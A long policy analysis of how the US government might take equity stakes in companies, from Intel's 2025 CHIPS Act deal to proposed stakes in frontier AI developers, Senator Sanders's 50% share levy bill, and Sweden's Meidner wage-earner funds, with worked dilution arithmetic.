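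Alphabet and Meta are therefore out of the committee's reach, however many of their shares foreigners own. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all raised money privately from abroad. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. The sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, and Qatar's fund also backed xAI before SpaceX bought it. The committee's power to review any of these stakes depends on the rights that came with them. Now that Anthropic and SpaceX are listed, they can also raise money from foreigners who buy shares on the exchange.

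Even where the committee has jurisdiction, it may have little leverage. Suppose a Gulf fund offers a developer $5 billion for a small stake and a board observer, and the committee will approve the deal only if the developer issues a golden share with a veto over model releases. The developer could raise the money from an American investor instead, or ask the fund to give up the observer so that the investment no longer needs review. U.S. Steel had no such alternative because its shareholders wanted a price that only Nippon was offering. The committee can also review completed investments that it never cleared, and the president can force the foreign investor to sell, but a forced sale threatens the investor more than the developer.

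The legal case would also be weaker, because the conditions have to address a risk that the foreign investment creates, and a model that can break into computer networks is just as dangerous if every shareholder is American. A developer could also argue that a veto over what it publishes restricts its freedom of speech, an objection that doesn't apply to a steel mill. Courts might still defer to the president on national security, as the *Harvard Law Review* article predicts they generally will, but the government would need that deference much more than it did with U.S. Steel.

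The committee would have the most leverage over a new developer that needs billions of dollars and can raise them only abroad. This could matter for the coverage gap, because a public owner is most likely to have missed developers that start late. But the government would have to make its demand while the developer still needed money, and probably before anyone knew whether its models would be good.

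The committee would have no role in a merger between SpaceX and Tesla, because both companies are American. To use the merger to obtain a golden share over xAI, the government would need the power to withhold some other approval, and the law governing that approval may not let it attach conditions as freely as section 721 does.

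## Intel, OpenAI and stakes obtained by bargaining

Intel was waiting for federal money, though it had no foreign buyer whose purchase the government could delay. It had been awarded more than any other company under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States. By the summer of 2025 it had received only $2.2 billion of about $11 billion. On 22 August it agreed to issue 9.9% of its stock to the government, which agreed to pay the rest.

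### The terms

The government promised $8.87 billion, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors about the deal. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of a grant for commercial factories. The other $3.2 billion was to come from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips. Intel had won both awards in 2024, apparently without having to give up any shares.

In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million new shares. The government received 274.6 million of them at $20.74 each when the deal closed on 27 August. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, and the government collects them at $20 each as it pays the Secure Enclave money. The average price was $20.47, slightly below the market price on the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. If the government never pays some of the Secure Enclave money, it still gets half of the corresponding shares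 for nothing, and Intel cancels the other half.

The government also got a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which runs its chip factories, falls below 51% within five years. The warrant is a weaker version of the veto over plant closures at U.S. Steel. Intel may sell control of its factories, but doing so would let the government buy cheap shares at the other shareholders' expense.

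Intel said the government would have no board seat and no "other governance or information rights", according to eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker*. The government must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against everyone else's. It can vote freely only on proposals that would breach the deal, make it hard for Intel to carry it out, or seriously damage the company's relationship with the government. It could not sell any shares for a year, and can now sell only through offerings to a wide range of investors.

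To get this stake, the government gave up some of the control it already had. A second notice, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August, lists the grant conditions that the deal removed, including construction milestones, workforce rules beyond what the law requires, and a duty to share cash from unusually successful projects. Tierney (2025), in *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, complains that the administration turned conditional grants into permanent capital with "no strings attached". That goes slightly too far, since Intel still cannot spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, or expand freely in certain foreign countries. But the government exchanged its power to withhold payments if Intel failed to finish a factory for nearly a tenth of the company, in shares it had to vote as the directors wished.

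The stake has been a very good investment. It was worth $36 billion in April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026). It later reached about $61 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion by late October, Mint reported in an article from the *Wall Street Journal*. The government lost about $20 billion on paper within weeks, more than twice what it had agreed to pay for the stake, but the stake was still worth far more than that price.

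The higher share price also strengthens the warrant. If the $41 billion covers all 433.3 million shares, each was worth about $95. If Intel had sold control of its factories when its shares were at that price, the government could have made about $18 billion by buying more shares at $20 each.

### How the government got its terms

In December 2024, Intel's chief financial officer called that year's grant agreement "ironclad". Three months later, Trump told Congress that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible, horrible thing", and his administration held back the remaining money while it sought new terms. On 7 August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his links to Chinese companies. Four days later, Tan went to the White House, where Trump says he suggested that the United States should get 10% of Intel.

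On 18 August David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, offered to release Intel's grants in exchange for about a tenth of the company, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, a summary of reporting by *WIRED*. Intel signed four days later. Its notes of a call with Shapiro, which became public in November 2026, record him warning the chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the board could refuse, but that he could not predict the consequences, Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel* reports. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes board materials that mention the "benefits of having a friend in this administration", including help with customers.

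The notes became public through an Intel shareholder's lawsuit. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, asks a Delaware court to cancel the government's shares. He argues that no law lets the government take them and that Intel got nothing meaningful in return, because it was already entitled to the money. He also objects to the voting promise, which in his view gave the directors control of 9.9% of the votes when they could have issued non-voting shares.

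Intel disputes these allegations. Its lawyers say that some negotiation did take place and that the deal made the remaining grants available immediately. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026, according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026).

The evidence of pressure is strong, but Paisner's claim that Intel got nothing is weaker. Intel had repeatedly delayed its Ohio factory and might have missed its milestones, which could have let the government demand money back. Escaping those milestones was probably worth a lot. Intel was also in no position to wait for a better offer, since it had lost $19 billion in 2024. *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a hostile Los Angeles Times column, calls Intel "a company desperate for cash".

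### The rest of the portfolio

Most of the companies in the government's portfolio got something specific in return for their equity. CBS News gives the terms of several deals. Trilogy Metals, a mineral exploration company, gave the Defense Department 10% of the company in a $35.6 million agreement. Lithium Americas gave warrants for 5% of its stock when the Energy Department let it postpone loan payments. MP Materials, which mines rare earths, sold the Defense Department $400 million of preferred stock. It also got a guaranteed minimum price for some of its output, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

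The *Wall Street Journal* had counted 43 announced deals involving shares or warrants by late October, whether or not they had closed. Cato's later list has 41 companies, and a company with two deals would appear only once. Most of the deals on Cato's list have not fully closed, so the government now owns shares in far fewer than 41 companies.

Of the 43 deals on the *Journal*'s list, 14 are in chips, at least 16 in minerals and other materials, and nine in quantum computing. The Council on Foreign Relations puts total spending at around $30 billion, compared with the February estimate of $10 billion. Jonathan Hillman, a senior fellow there, says the portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

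The US government intends to invest $175 million in the fusion company Helion in exchange for non-voting shares, according to Realtid's *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, owns about a third of Helion, but the government's stake would give it no rights in OpenAI.

The legal basis for the portfolio is uncertain. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring companies that receive CHIPS Act grants to give the government shares or warrants. The Senate did not adopt their amendment, and the Act neither authorizes nor forbids such terms. Lawfare argues that the Act's broad wording on contracts probably permits the Intel deal, even though paying Intel sooner for building less goes against the law's purpose. For MP Materials, the government appears to have relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets it support industries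 that matter for defence. The Council on Foreign Relations is more doubtful. It notes that earlier governments used these laws for grants, loans and subsidies without taking ownership stakes, and it calls the change "potentially illegal".

A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to have clearly authorized any agency decision of great economic or political importance. That argument would be stronger against stakes in the leading AI companies than against a one-tenth stake in a small mining company.

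In 2025 Lawfare doubted that anyone would soon bring such a case, since a company that agrees to a deal will rarely sue over it. It listed three possible plaintiffs: a company that lost a licence because it refused to give shares, a competitor, and a shareholder whose holding the deal had diluted. Paisner, in the third group, sued less than seven months after Intel signed. Congress may also intervene. Democrats take control of it in 2027, and DeHaven, the Cato analyst, expects them to examine the equity stakes. Intel warned investors in 2025 that Congress, the courts or the executive branch could later declare the deal void.

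### Nvidia

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would be a harder company to bargain with. On 23 November 2026 Trump told CNBC he would have "loved" to take a stake in it but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. The next day he told the *New York Post* that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint (2026). White House officials said on 1 December that people should take the idea seriously, though the administration had not raised it with the company.

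It is unclear what the government would offer. Nvidia has received no grants comparable to Intel's, and it forecasts 75% sales growth for 2028. But it needs export licences to sell advanced chips in China, and the government has already made money from these licences. In August 2025 Trump announced that the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 chip sales there (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*). The share for the more powerful H200 was 25%. Paisner has sued Nvidia's directors over these payments as well, and the company's lawyers say it only confirmed that it would follow federal regulations.

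Primack sees another source of leverage in the position of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The board reinstated Huang in November after Trump publicly pressed it to, and he may find it hard to refuse a president to whom he partly owes his job. But this leverage depends on Huang's circumstances, so the government could not use it on the next company.

### The proposals for AI companies

Altman first suggested public stakes in AI companies to Trump in 2025, according to a NOTUS report summarized in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI* (Thubron, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth by investing in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. The paper left policymakers and AI companies to decide who would supply the first assets. Such a fund might own very little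 of any frontier developer, because it would be meant to spread its money widely.

In early June Trump told reporters that his team would look into giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. He promised to meet "the top 12 or 15 executives very shortly". Semafor reported that his cabinet had not decided what to do with the shares. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, which would invest on behalf of the state.

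In July, the *Financial Times* reported Altman's plan for each developer to contribute a 5% stake. OpenAI's offer depended on Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta doing the same, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*. OpenAI based the plan on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that giving up the shares could improve OpenAI's relations with the administration and head off a public backlash. It would also cost much less than Sanders's June bill, which would require a 50% stake and board seats.

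Accounts of the plan disagree about which companies it includes. Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and values 5% of the six at about $800 billion. The list leaves out xAI, so a fund built on it would be missing a domestic AI developer from the start.

The government would struggle to buy stakes of this size. OpenAI has sought funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. At that valuation, a 5% stake would cost $70 billion, more than twice what the government has committed to its whole portfolio. The companies would therefore have to give the shares away, or Congress would have to compel them to.

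OpenAI is the only developer known to have offered shares. Anthropic reportedly stayed out of the talks, although a policy framework it published in June mentioned sovereign wealth funds and investment accounts for citizens. Executives at Meta and Microsoft had reacted coolly by mid-June. When Trump gathered AI executives at the end of September, they signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security. In October he said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but by early December neither the government nor any developer had announced a deal.

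### The holdout problem

Suppose five developers are each worth $1 trillion, and giving up 5% would cost each one's shareholders $50 billion. If the government responds with lighter regulation for the whole industry, every developer benefits whether it contributed or not, so each would prefer that only the other four gave up equity. The government could instead reward only the contributors, perhaps by approving their models faster. Developers that refused would then be at a disadvantage, but the government would be favouring companies it partly owned, which is what DeHaven fears.

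Altman's condition that all the developers take part stops any one of them from keeping its shares and benefiting from the others' contributions, because its refusal would end the plan. But the condition also means the plan fails if even one developer thinks the benefits are worth less than 5% of its shares, and Meta may well think so.

Each board would also need a reason to give the shares away. A shareholder sued Intel's directors even though they could point to $5.7 billion in cash. Directors who gave away $50 billion of stock in return for goodwill would find their decision harder to defend in court. Anthropic's board might have more freedom to do this than most, because the company's charter commits it to a public purpose.

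The CHIPS Act is a good example of how much a company's need matters. The Biden administration decided against asking chipmakers for equity, partly because most would have refused the grants and kept manufacturing in Asia. The Trump administration got equity from Intel under the same law, after the company ran into serious trouble.

Frontier developers can raise money from private investors, so the government would need to withhold something those investors cannot provide. The table lists the main things it could withhold.

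| Lever | Recent use | Frontier developers it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Intel's CHIPS Act money | None is known to depend on them |
| Federal contracts | The White House barred Anthropic from federal work | Those that sell to the government, and especially xAI, whose parent SpaceX launches its satellites and astronauts |
| Export licences | Payments on Nvidia's sales to China; controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Any developer with foreign users |
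| Release approvals | OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved | Any developer with a powerful new model |

The White House barred Anthropic from federal contracts after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to control weapons, but Anthropic still went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The threat of losing federal contracts would probably worry SpaceX much more.

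The export controls of June 2026 hurt Anthropic more. It had to block all access to Mythos and Fable until the government let it restore service. Semafor suggested that the controls could become a step towards a public stake. There is no public sign that the government asked for shares in exchange for lifting the controls, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have agreed.

Release approvals have the widest reach, since every developer needs to release new models. But under the June 2026 executive order, the government only asks companies to submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release. The developer most eager to release early could ignore the request unless the government backed it with a compulsory measure, such as export controls.

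A government that used these levers against all five developers at once might get them to sign as quickly as Intel did, but the stakes would be voluntary only in name. Lawfare predicts that someone will eventually sue if the government regularly demands shares for contracts, permits and licences. A developer that had lost a licence for refusing would have a more direct grievance than Paisner.

The government might also give up too much for its shares. If it can already delay the release of a dangerous model, it has much of the power that a public owner concerned about safety would want. To get shares in Intel, the government dropped the milestones that let it insist on new factories. If it gave OpenAI easier approvals in return for 5% of the company, it would likewise be trading away its control over releases.

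## The proposed US tax paid in shares

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which would impose a share levy on large American AI companies. Each company with enough AI revenue would have to create new shares and give them to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of the company. Companies would owe the shares as a tax, so the government would not have to bargain for them and boards could not refuse, although they could refuse Altman's 5% plan.

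In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a *New York Times* article, Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them. He therefore regards AI as a public resource, like Alaska's oil, and wants the public to share the wealth it creates and have a say in what the companies do. A tax on profits would achieve neither aim at present, because it would carry no votes and most AI companies don't yet make a profit. According to Columbia Gorge News, Sanders described the rival proposals as offering "5% of our profits back into the government", but the plan Altman put forward in July was for 5% of the shares.

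### How the levy works

The company pays with newly created shares, so nobody has to hand over shares they already own. Suppose a company has N shares and the government must hold a fraction f of the company afterwards. The number of new shares, x, must satisfy x/(N + x) = f, which gives

x = N × f/(1 − f).

The table applies the formula to a company with 1 billion shares worth $800 each, or $800 billion in total. The calculation assumes that the levy does not change the company's total value.

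| Government's fraction | New shares | Price per share afterwards | Value left to existing holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6 million | $760 | $760 billion |
| 50% | 1 billion | $400 | $400 billion |
| 60% | 1.5 billion | $320 | $320 billion |

To give the government half, the company has to double its number of shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a think tank that favours free markets, gives the example of a company that has 100 shares and must create 100 more. Existing holders keep all their shares, but each share is worth half as much. The company's money, staff and computers stay the same.

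The levy avoids a common problem with wealth taxes, which is having to value private companies. The government would not need to know what a company such as OpenAI is worth, because it would take half of the shares at any valuation.

Several clauses are meant to stop companies from weakening the levy. The new shares must match the existing ones class by class, so if founders hold shares with extra votes, the government gets an equal number of those. The company must issue the shares even if its charter limits how many it can create or requires shareholders to approve them. It also cannot reduce the levy by buying back its own shares first. If the company in the table bought back 200 million shares before the levy, it would apparently still owe 1 billion new ones, and the government would end up with about 56%. This conflicts with the rule that the government should hold 50%, and the bill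 doesn't specify how far back the Treasury should look for buybacks.

A company that pays too little would owe a penalty in shares, which the Treasury would calculate by using 60% in the formula instead of 50%. The penalty is the 60% amount minus whatever the company has paid, and the bill adds it to the original tax. Read literally, this means a company with 1 billion shares that had paid nothing would owe 2.5 billion more, giving the government about 71%. The intended total is presumably 60%. A company that fails to file a return would also owe $1 million, a negligible amount for a company of this size.

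The levy would begin 90 days after the bill became law. Companies that reached the revenue threshold later would pay at that point. The shares would go into a fund run by a seven-member commission, which would vote the shares.

### Raising money after the levy

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls this a "one-time" tax in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The tax applies once to the shares that exist when it begins, but whenever a company later issues shares to anyone else, it must give the fund an equal number. Otherwise the fund's 50% stake would shrink with each sale, and AI developers sell a lot of shares.

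This makes selling shares expensive for the existing private holders. After the first levy, the company in the table has 2 billion shares at $400 each, half of them in the fund. Suppose it sells $100 billion of new shares to pay for data centres. The cash raises the company's value to $900 billion. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $100 billion they pay, and the fund gets the same number of shares for nothing. That leaves $700 billion for the 2 billion shares that already existed, so the price falls to $350. The next table compares this with two alternatives, in billions of dollars.

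| Holder | Before | Sells shares, fund gets as many | Sells shares, fund gets none | Borrows instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier private holders | 400 | 350 | 400 | 400 |
| Fund | 400 | 450 | 400 | 400 |
| New investors | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All shares | 800 | 900 | 900 | 800 |

The earlier private holders lose $50 billion, and the fund gains it. Their loss is always half of the amount raised, however large the company is. New investors lose nothing, because they pay a lower price that accounts for the fund's free shares. If the fund got no new shares, it would lose no money either, but its stake would fall from 50% to about 44%.

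If the company borrowed the $100 billion, it would owe the fund nothing, since the levy applies only to stock and partnership interests. The private holders would gain as long as the investment earned more than the lenders charged. If the company sold new shares instead, the investment would have to add $200 billion to the company's value just to keep the private holders' stake at $400 billion. If the $100 billion went into a data centre that added $150 billion, they would lose $25 billion if the company had sold shares to pay for it, but gain $25 billion if it had borrowed.

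Directors who answered to those shareholders would borrow whenever they could. Borrowing would suit a company with a steady income, but a developer that is losing money has to pay interest out of its savings, and one bad year could bankrupt it. Lenders also get their money back before shareholders do, so a levy that pushed developers into debt would make the fund's shares riskier.

The tax would cost the most for developers that depend on outside investors. If it had applied when Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November, it would have cost the company's earlier private holders more than $50 billion. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising revenue, but the bill would separate their AI businesses from their other businesses, so the AI businesses would need outside money too.

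The same rule covers shares that a company gives its staff, including shares from options it granted before the levy. If it gives them $1 billion of shares, the fund gets another $1 billion. The fund's holding then keeps its full value, so the private holders bear the whole cost of the award, compared with half the cost of a cash bonus. Companies would therefore have a reason to pay staff in cash, or with bonuses that track the share price but involve no shares, though a young developer may not have the cash.

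Alternatively, the fund could protect its half with a right to buy half of each new issue at the price other investors pay. In the example, the fund and the new investors would each put in $50 billion, and nobody's existing holding would lose value. But under the bill, the fund might have very little money to buy shares with.

### The $7 trillion estimate and the $1,000 payment

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion "at current valuations" and that paying out 5% a year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 a year for each of roughly 340 million people. (The payment would be annual, not monthly as in Reason's headline, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*.) But payments of this size would use nearly all of the 5%, leaving almost nothing for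 the health care, education and housing that the money is also supposed to support.

The $7 trillion figure is harder to check because the announcement gives neither a list of companies nor a method. For half of each company to add up to that amount, the companies would need to be worth $14 trillion together. When Sanders unveiled the plan, investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), and OpenAI was worth $852 billion. Half of their combined value is only about $0.9 trillion.

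The rest would have to come mostly from the technology giants. Hill and Menke value 5% of six large companies at about $800 billion, which would make half of them worth about $8 trillion, so Sanders's estimate is easy to reach if it counts whole companies. But the bill would take half of only their AI businesses, and nobody knows what Google's AI business would be worth without its search engine. The bill also covers chips, data centres and advanced robotics, however, and Reason expects it to reach Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell. The estimate is plausible, but it depends heavily on what counts as an AI business.

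Reason also argues that the bill would lower the valuations behind the estimate. This is probably right, because investors would pay less for a company that had to give away a share for each one it sold, and whose government-appointed directors could put public goals ahead of profit. Each 10% fall in valuations would cut the annual payout by $35 billion, or about $100 per person.

Share prices can fall that far without any new law. The Democrats' election victory triggered a sell-off in technology shares on 5 November that wiped out trillions of dollars, according to Business Today's *Tough regulations ahead?*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in value in the days after its chief executive resigned. A fund that owned half of Nvidia would have lost about $500 billion.

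A fund worth $7 trillion might still not have $350 billion to spend, because it would hold shares and get cash only from dividends or by selling them. Many AI developers pay no dividends because they spend more than they earn. If the fund's companies paid an average dividend of 0.5% of their value, it would receive $35 billion a year, enough for about $100 per person. To cover the full $1,000 from dividends, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, since private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. The companies could not then spend that money on the research and data centres that are supposed to make the fund grow.

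The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, which protects the public's half of each company. The commission could still choose to sell. If it sold 5% of the fund's shares every year, the fund's stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. Later levies would not restore the stake, because they match only newly issued shares. To keep its votes, the commission would therefore have to keep payments small until the companies paid much larger dividends.

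The bill doesn't guarantee the payments either. Each year, 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs, would be "authorized to be appropriated". In American budgeting, this means Congress may spend the money but must pass another law to do so, and it could approve a smaller amount or nothing.

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as models, but both built their funds with oil money that they could spread across many investments. Norway limits annual spending to 3% of its fund, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). At that rate, a $7 trillion fund would pay about $620 per person. Alaska's annual payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, according to figures in Sanders's own bill. Payments from a fund that held only AI companies could vary even more.

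### Critics and replies

Sanders told AP that the public would not lose any money "even if there is a bust in the bubble". He is right in a narrow sense, because the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But people who relied on the payment would lose some or all of it. A housing programme that the fund supported might lose its money in a recession, when other tax revenue was falling too.

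In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that state ownership would give the government a reason to make sure these companies never fail. The bill forbids the commission from using the fund's money to rescue them. But Congress could rescue them with other money, and it would face more pressure to do so if every voter expected a payment from the fund.

The American Action Forum worries that companies would use their government directors to win contracts or get rules that keep out new competitors. Since the government would own half of every large company, it would have little reason to protect one from another, but it might favour all of them over companies below the bill's threshold of $200 million in annual AI sales.

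Another danger is that companies with the same half-owner might compete less. American Action Forum points out that federal law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competing companies. The bill bans the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the fund's directors had the same goals.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the bill "a war on building startups in America" (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill*). Tan exaggerates, but the bill would make it harder for founders to raise money. Investors who expected a start-up to pass the threshold would expect half of it to go to the fund, so they would pay about half as much per share from the beginning. Founders would then have to sell about twice as many shares to raise the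 same amount.

Sanders's main reply to objections like these is that the companies built their wealth on other people's work. That is a reasonable argument for paying the public something, but it doesn't explain why the public should get 50% rather than 5% or 20%. He told AP that the bill was "the best that we could do at the moment", which suggests he wanted to go further.

Reason sees a central contradiction in the bill, because the fund's directors would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare and other goals even at the expense of profit, while the payments would depend on the companies doing well. Sanders openly wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and a government can sensibly accept less money in return for more safety, but the payments would make slowing AI politically harder. If a six-month delay to new models caused a lasting 10% fall in AI share prices, everyone's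 payment would drop by about $100 a year. Axios saw a similar conflict of interest for the administration in OpenAI's proposed 5% stake, and Sanders's bill would give every voter the same kind of conflict.

### After the November elections

The bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later step. Fortune (2026) reported that no other senator had officially sponsored it at its introduction. In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Mollenkamp judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. A congressional report in August warned that it could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

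Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, which will let him hold hearings on AI. But tax bills normally go to the Finance Committee. S. 4825 will also lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

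Sanders has other priorities for now. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", and the bill he plans to bring back in January would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, mentions the $1,000 payments only as something he proposed in the summer. NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* reports that other Democrats are concentrating on electricity prices, independent safety tests and companies' legal liability. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that divided government makes it uncertain what can pass.

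Trump could veto the levy. He has pursued stakes through deals and repeatedly opposed mandatory federal limits on AI, although he told reporters in June that a public stake in AI could become "a partnership with the American public". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and even if every Democrat voted for the levy, supporters would be 11 votes short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House. The levy is therefore very unlikely to become law before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

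The bill may affect bargaining sooner than that. For the $800 billion company in the first table, giving up 5% would cost shareholders $40 billion, while the levy would cost them $400 billion. If giving up 5% were certain to prevent the levy, it would be worth doing once the board thought the levy had more than a 10% chance of passing. But it would not be certain to, because a Congress willing to take half of a company could do so whether or not the company had given up 5%.

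## State shares across a whole sector in Sweden, mining countries and China

Swedish trade unions proposed a share levy half a century before Sanders did. Their plan would have covered most of the Swedish economy, but it would have taken decades to reach a half stake in companies. Sanders's bill would take half of each large AI company at once.

Sweden's main union confederation, LO, bargained for equal pay for the same work at every company. This raised low wages, but workers at the most profitable companies accepted less than their employers could have paid, and the difference went to shareholders. LO asked one of its economists, Rudolf Meidner, to find a remedy. *Employee Investment Funds* (Meidner, 1978) lists three aims: to support the wage policy, to stop wealth from concentrating among existing owners, and to give employees more influence over the economy.

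### Meidner's arithmetic

Under Meidner's plan, every company with more than 50 or 100 employees (he left the exact number open) would each year issue new voting shares worth 20% of its pre-tax profits to union-controlled funds. The money would stay in the business, so the company could still invest it (Ikebe 2022, *Contradictions of Social Democracy*).

Suppose a company has 100 shares and its yearly profits equal 10% of their value. A fifth of those profits is 2% of the value, so the company issues two new shares in the first year, and the total grows by 2% every year after that. The private owners still have their original 100 shares. After n years, the funds own this fraction of the company:

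1 − 1/1.02ⁿ

1.02 to the 35th power is almost exactly 2, so the funds own half after 35 years. LO's own table, which Ikebe reproduces, gives 49%, presumably because its assumptions differ slightly. Part of that table follows.

| Years after the start | Profits of 5% | Profits of 10% | Profits of 15% | Profits of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 24% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 32% | 43% | 52% |
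| 35 | 29% | 49% | 62% | 72% |
| 50 | 38% | 62% | 75% | 84% |

The funds would gain control of the most profitable companies first. OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's 8 Trillion Question* cites a projection for the car maker Volvo in which employees reached "working control" in five years and a majority within twenty. Reaching a majority within twenty years implies profits of about 20%, which would give the funds only 17% of the shares after five years. The projection must therefore assume that Volvo's other shareholders were too scattered to outvote the funds.

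Under Meidner's rule, a company that made a loss would issue no shares to the funds, so most of today's AI developers would owe nothing, however valuable they were. Selling shares to investors would also limit the funds' stake. If the company in the example sold new shares equal to 5% of its existing ones every year, the funds would receive only two of every seven new shares, and their stake could never rise above about 29%. Sanders's bill avoids both problems because it applies regardless of profits and gives the public fund a matching share for each one sold.

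Meidner and his colleagues anticipated several ways companies might resist. At the telecommunications company LM Ericsson, 16% of the shareholders had 190 times as many votes as the other 84%, so the plan barred companies from giving the funds shares with less voting power. They wanted to value shares by a company's assets, because large shareholders could easily manipulate prices on the small Swedish stock market. They also proposed safeguards against owners who hid profits by paying themselves high salaries. The funds could never sell their shares, and individual workers could not cash them in.

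In 2021, five years before he offered 5% of OpenAI, Altman suggested a similar plan in an essay called *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into an American Equity Fund. Meidner's rule would produce the same rate for a company with profits of 12.5%, but Altman's levy would also apply to companies making a loss. Two years of the levy would take about as much as his later one-time offer. A fund that kept all the shares would own half of a company after about 27 years, if the company issued no others. But Altman wanted to distribute money and shares to citizens every year, which would spread the votes among millions of people.

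### The funds Sweden got

LO's congress adopted Meidner's plan in June 1976. The Social Democrats, the party allied with the unions, lost power that September, and their leaders thought the plan too radical. In 1978 a joint report by LO and the party raised the threshold to 500 employees and made the scheme voluntary for smaller companies. A threshold based on staff would suit AI poorly, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek had about 200 employees when its R1 model became famous in January 2025.

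The more damaging change came in 1981, when a group led by Kjell-Olof Feldt, who became finance minister the next year, dropped the compulsory share issues. Companies would instead pay the funds in cash, which the funds would use to buy shares at market prices.

This made coverage depend on whether owners would sell. Only about 130 of Sweden's roughly 100,000 joint-stock companies were on the Stockholm exchange, according to Ikebe, and only 3% to 6% of the listed shares changed hands in a year. The owners of the other companies could refuse to sell. Feldt thought the funds could buy enough shares only if private owners did not organize to resist, and they were already organizing by then.

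Parliament passed a still weaker version in December 1983, which Westerberg (2022) describes in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*. Five regional funds opened in 1984, financed by a higher pension contribution from employers and a 20% tax on profits above SEK 500,000. Each received SEK 400 million a year until 1990, or about SEK 14 billion for all five over the seven years. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and the limit fell to 6% in 1989. A fund could pass half of its votes to the company's local union, so the union got at most 4% from each fund.

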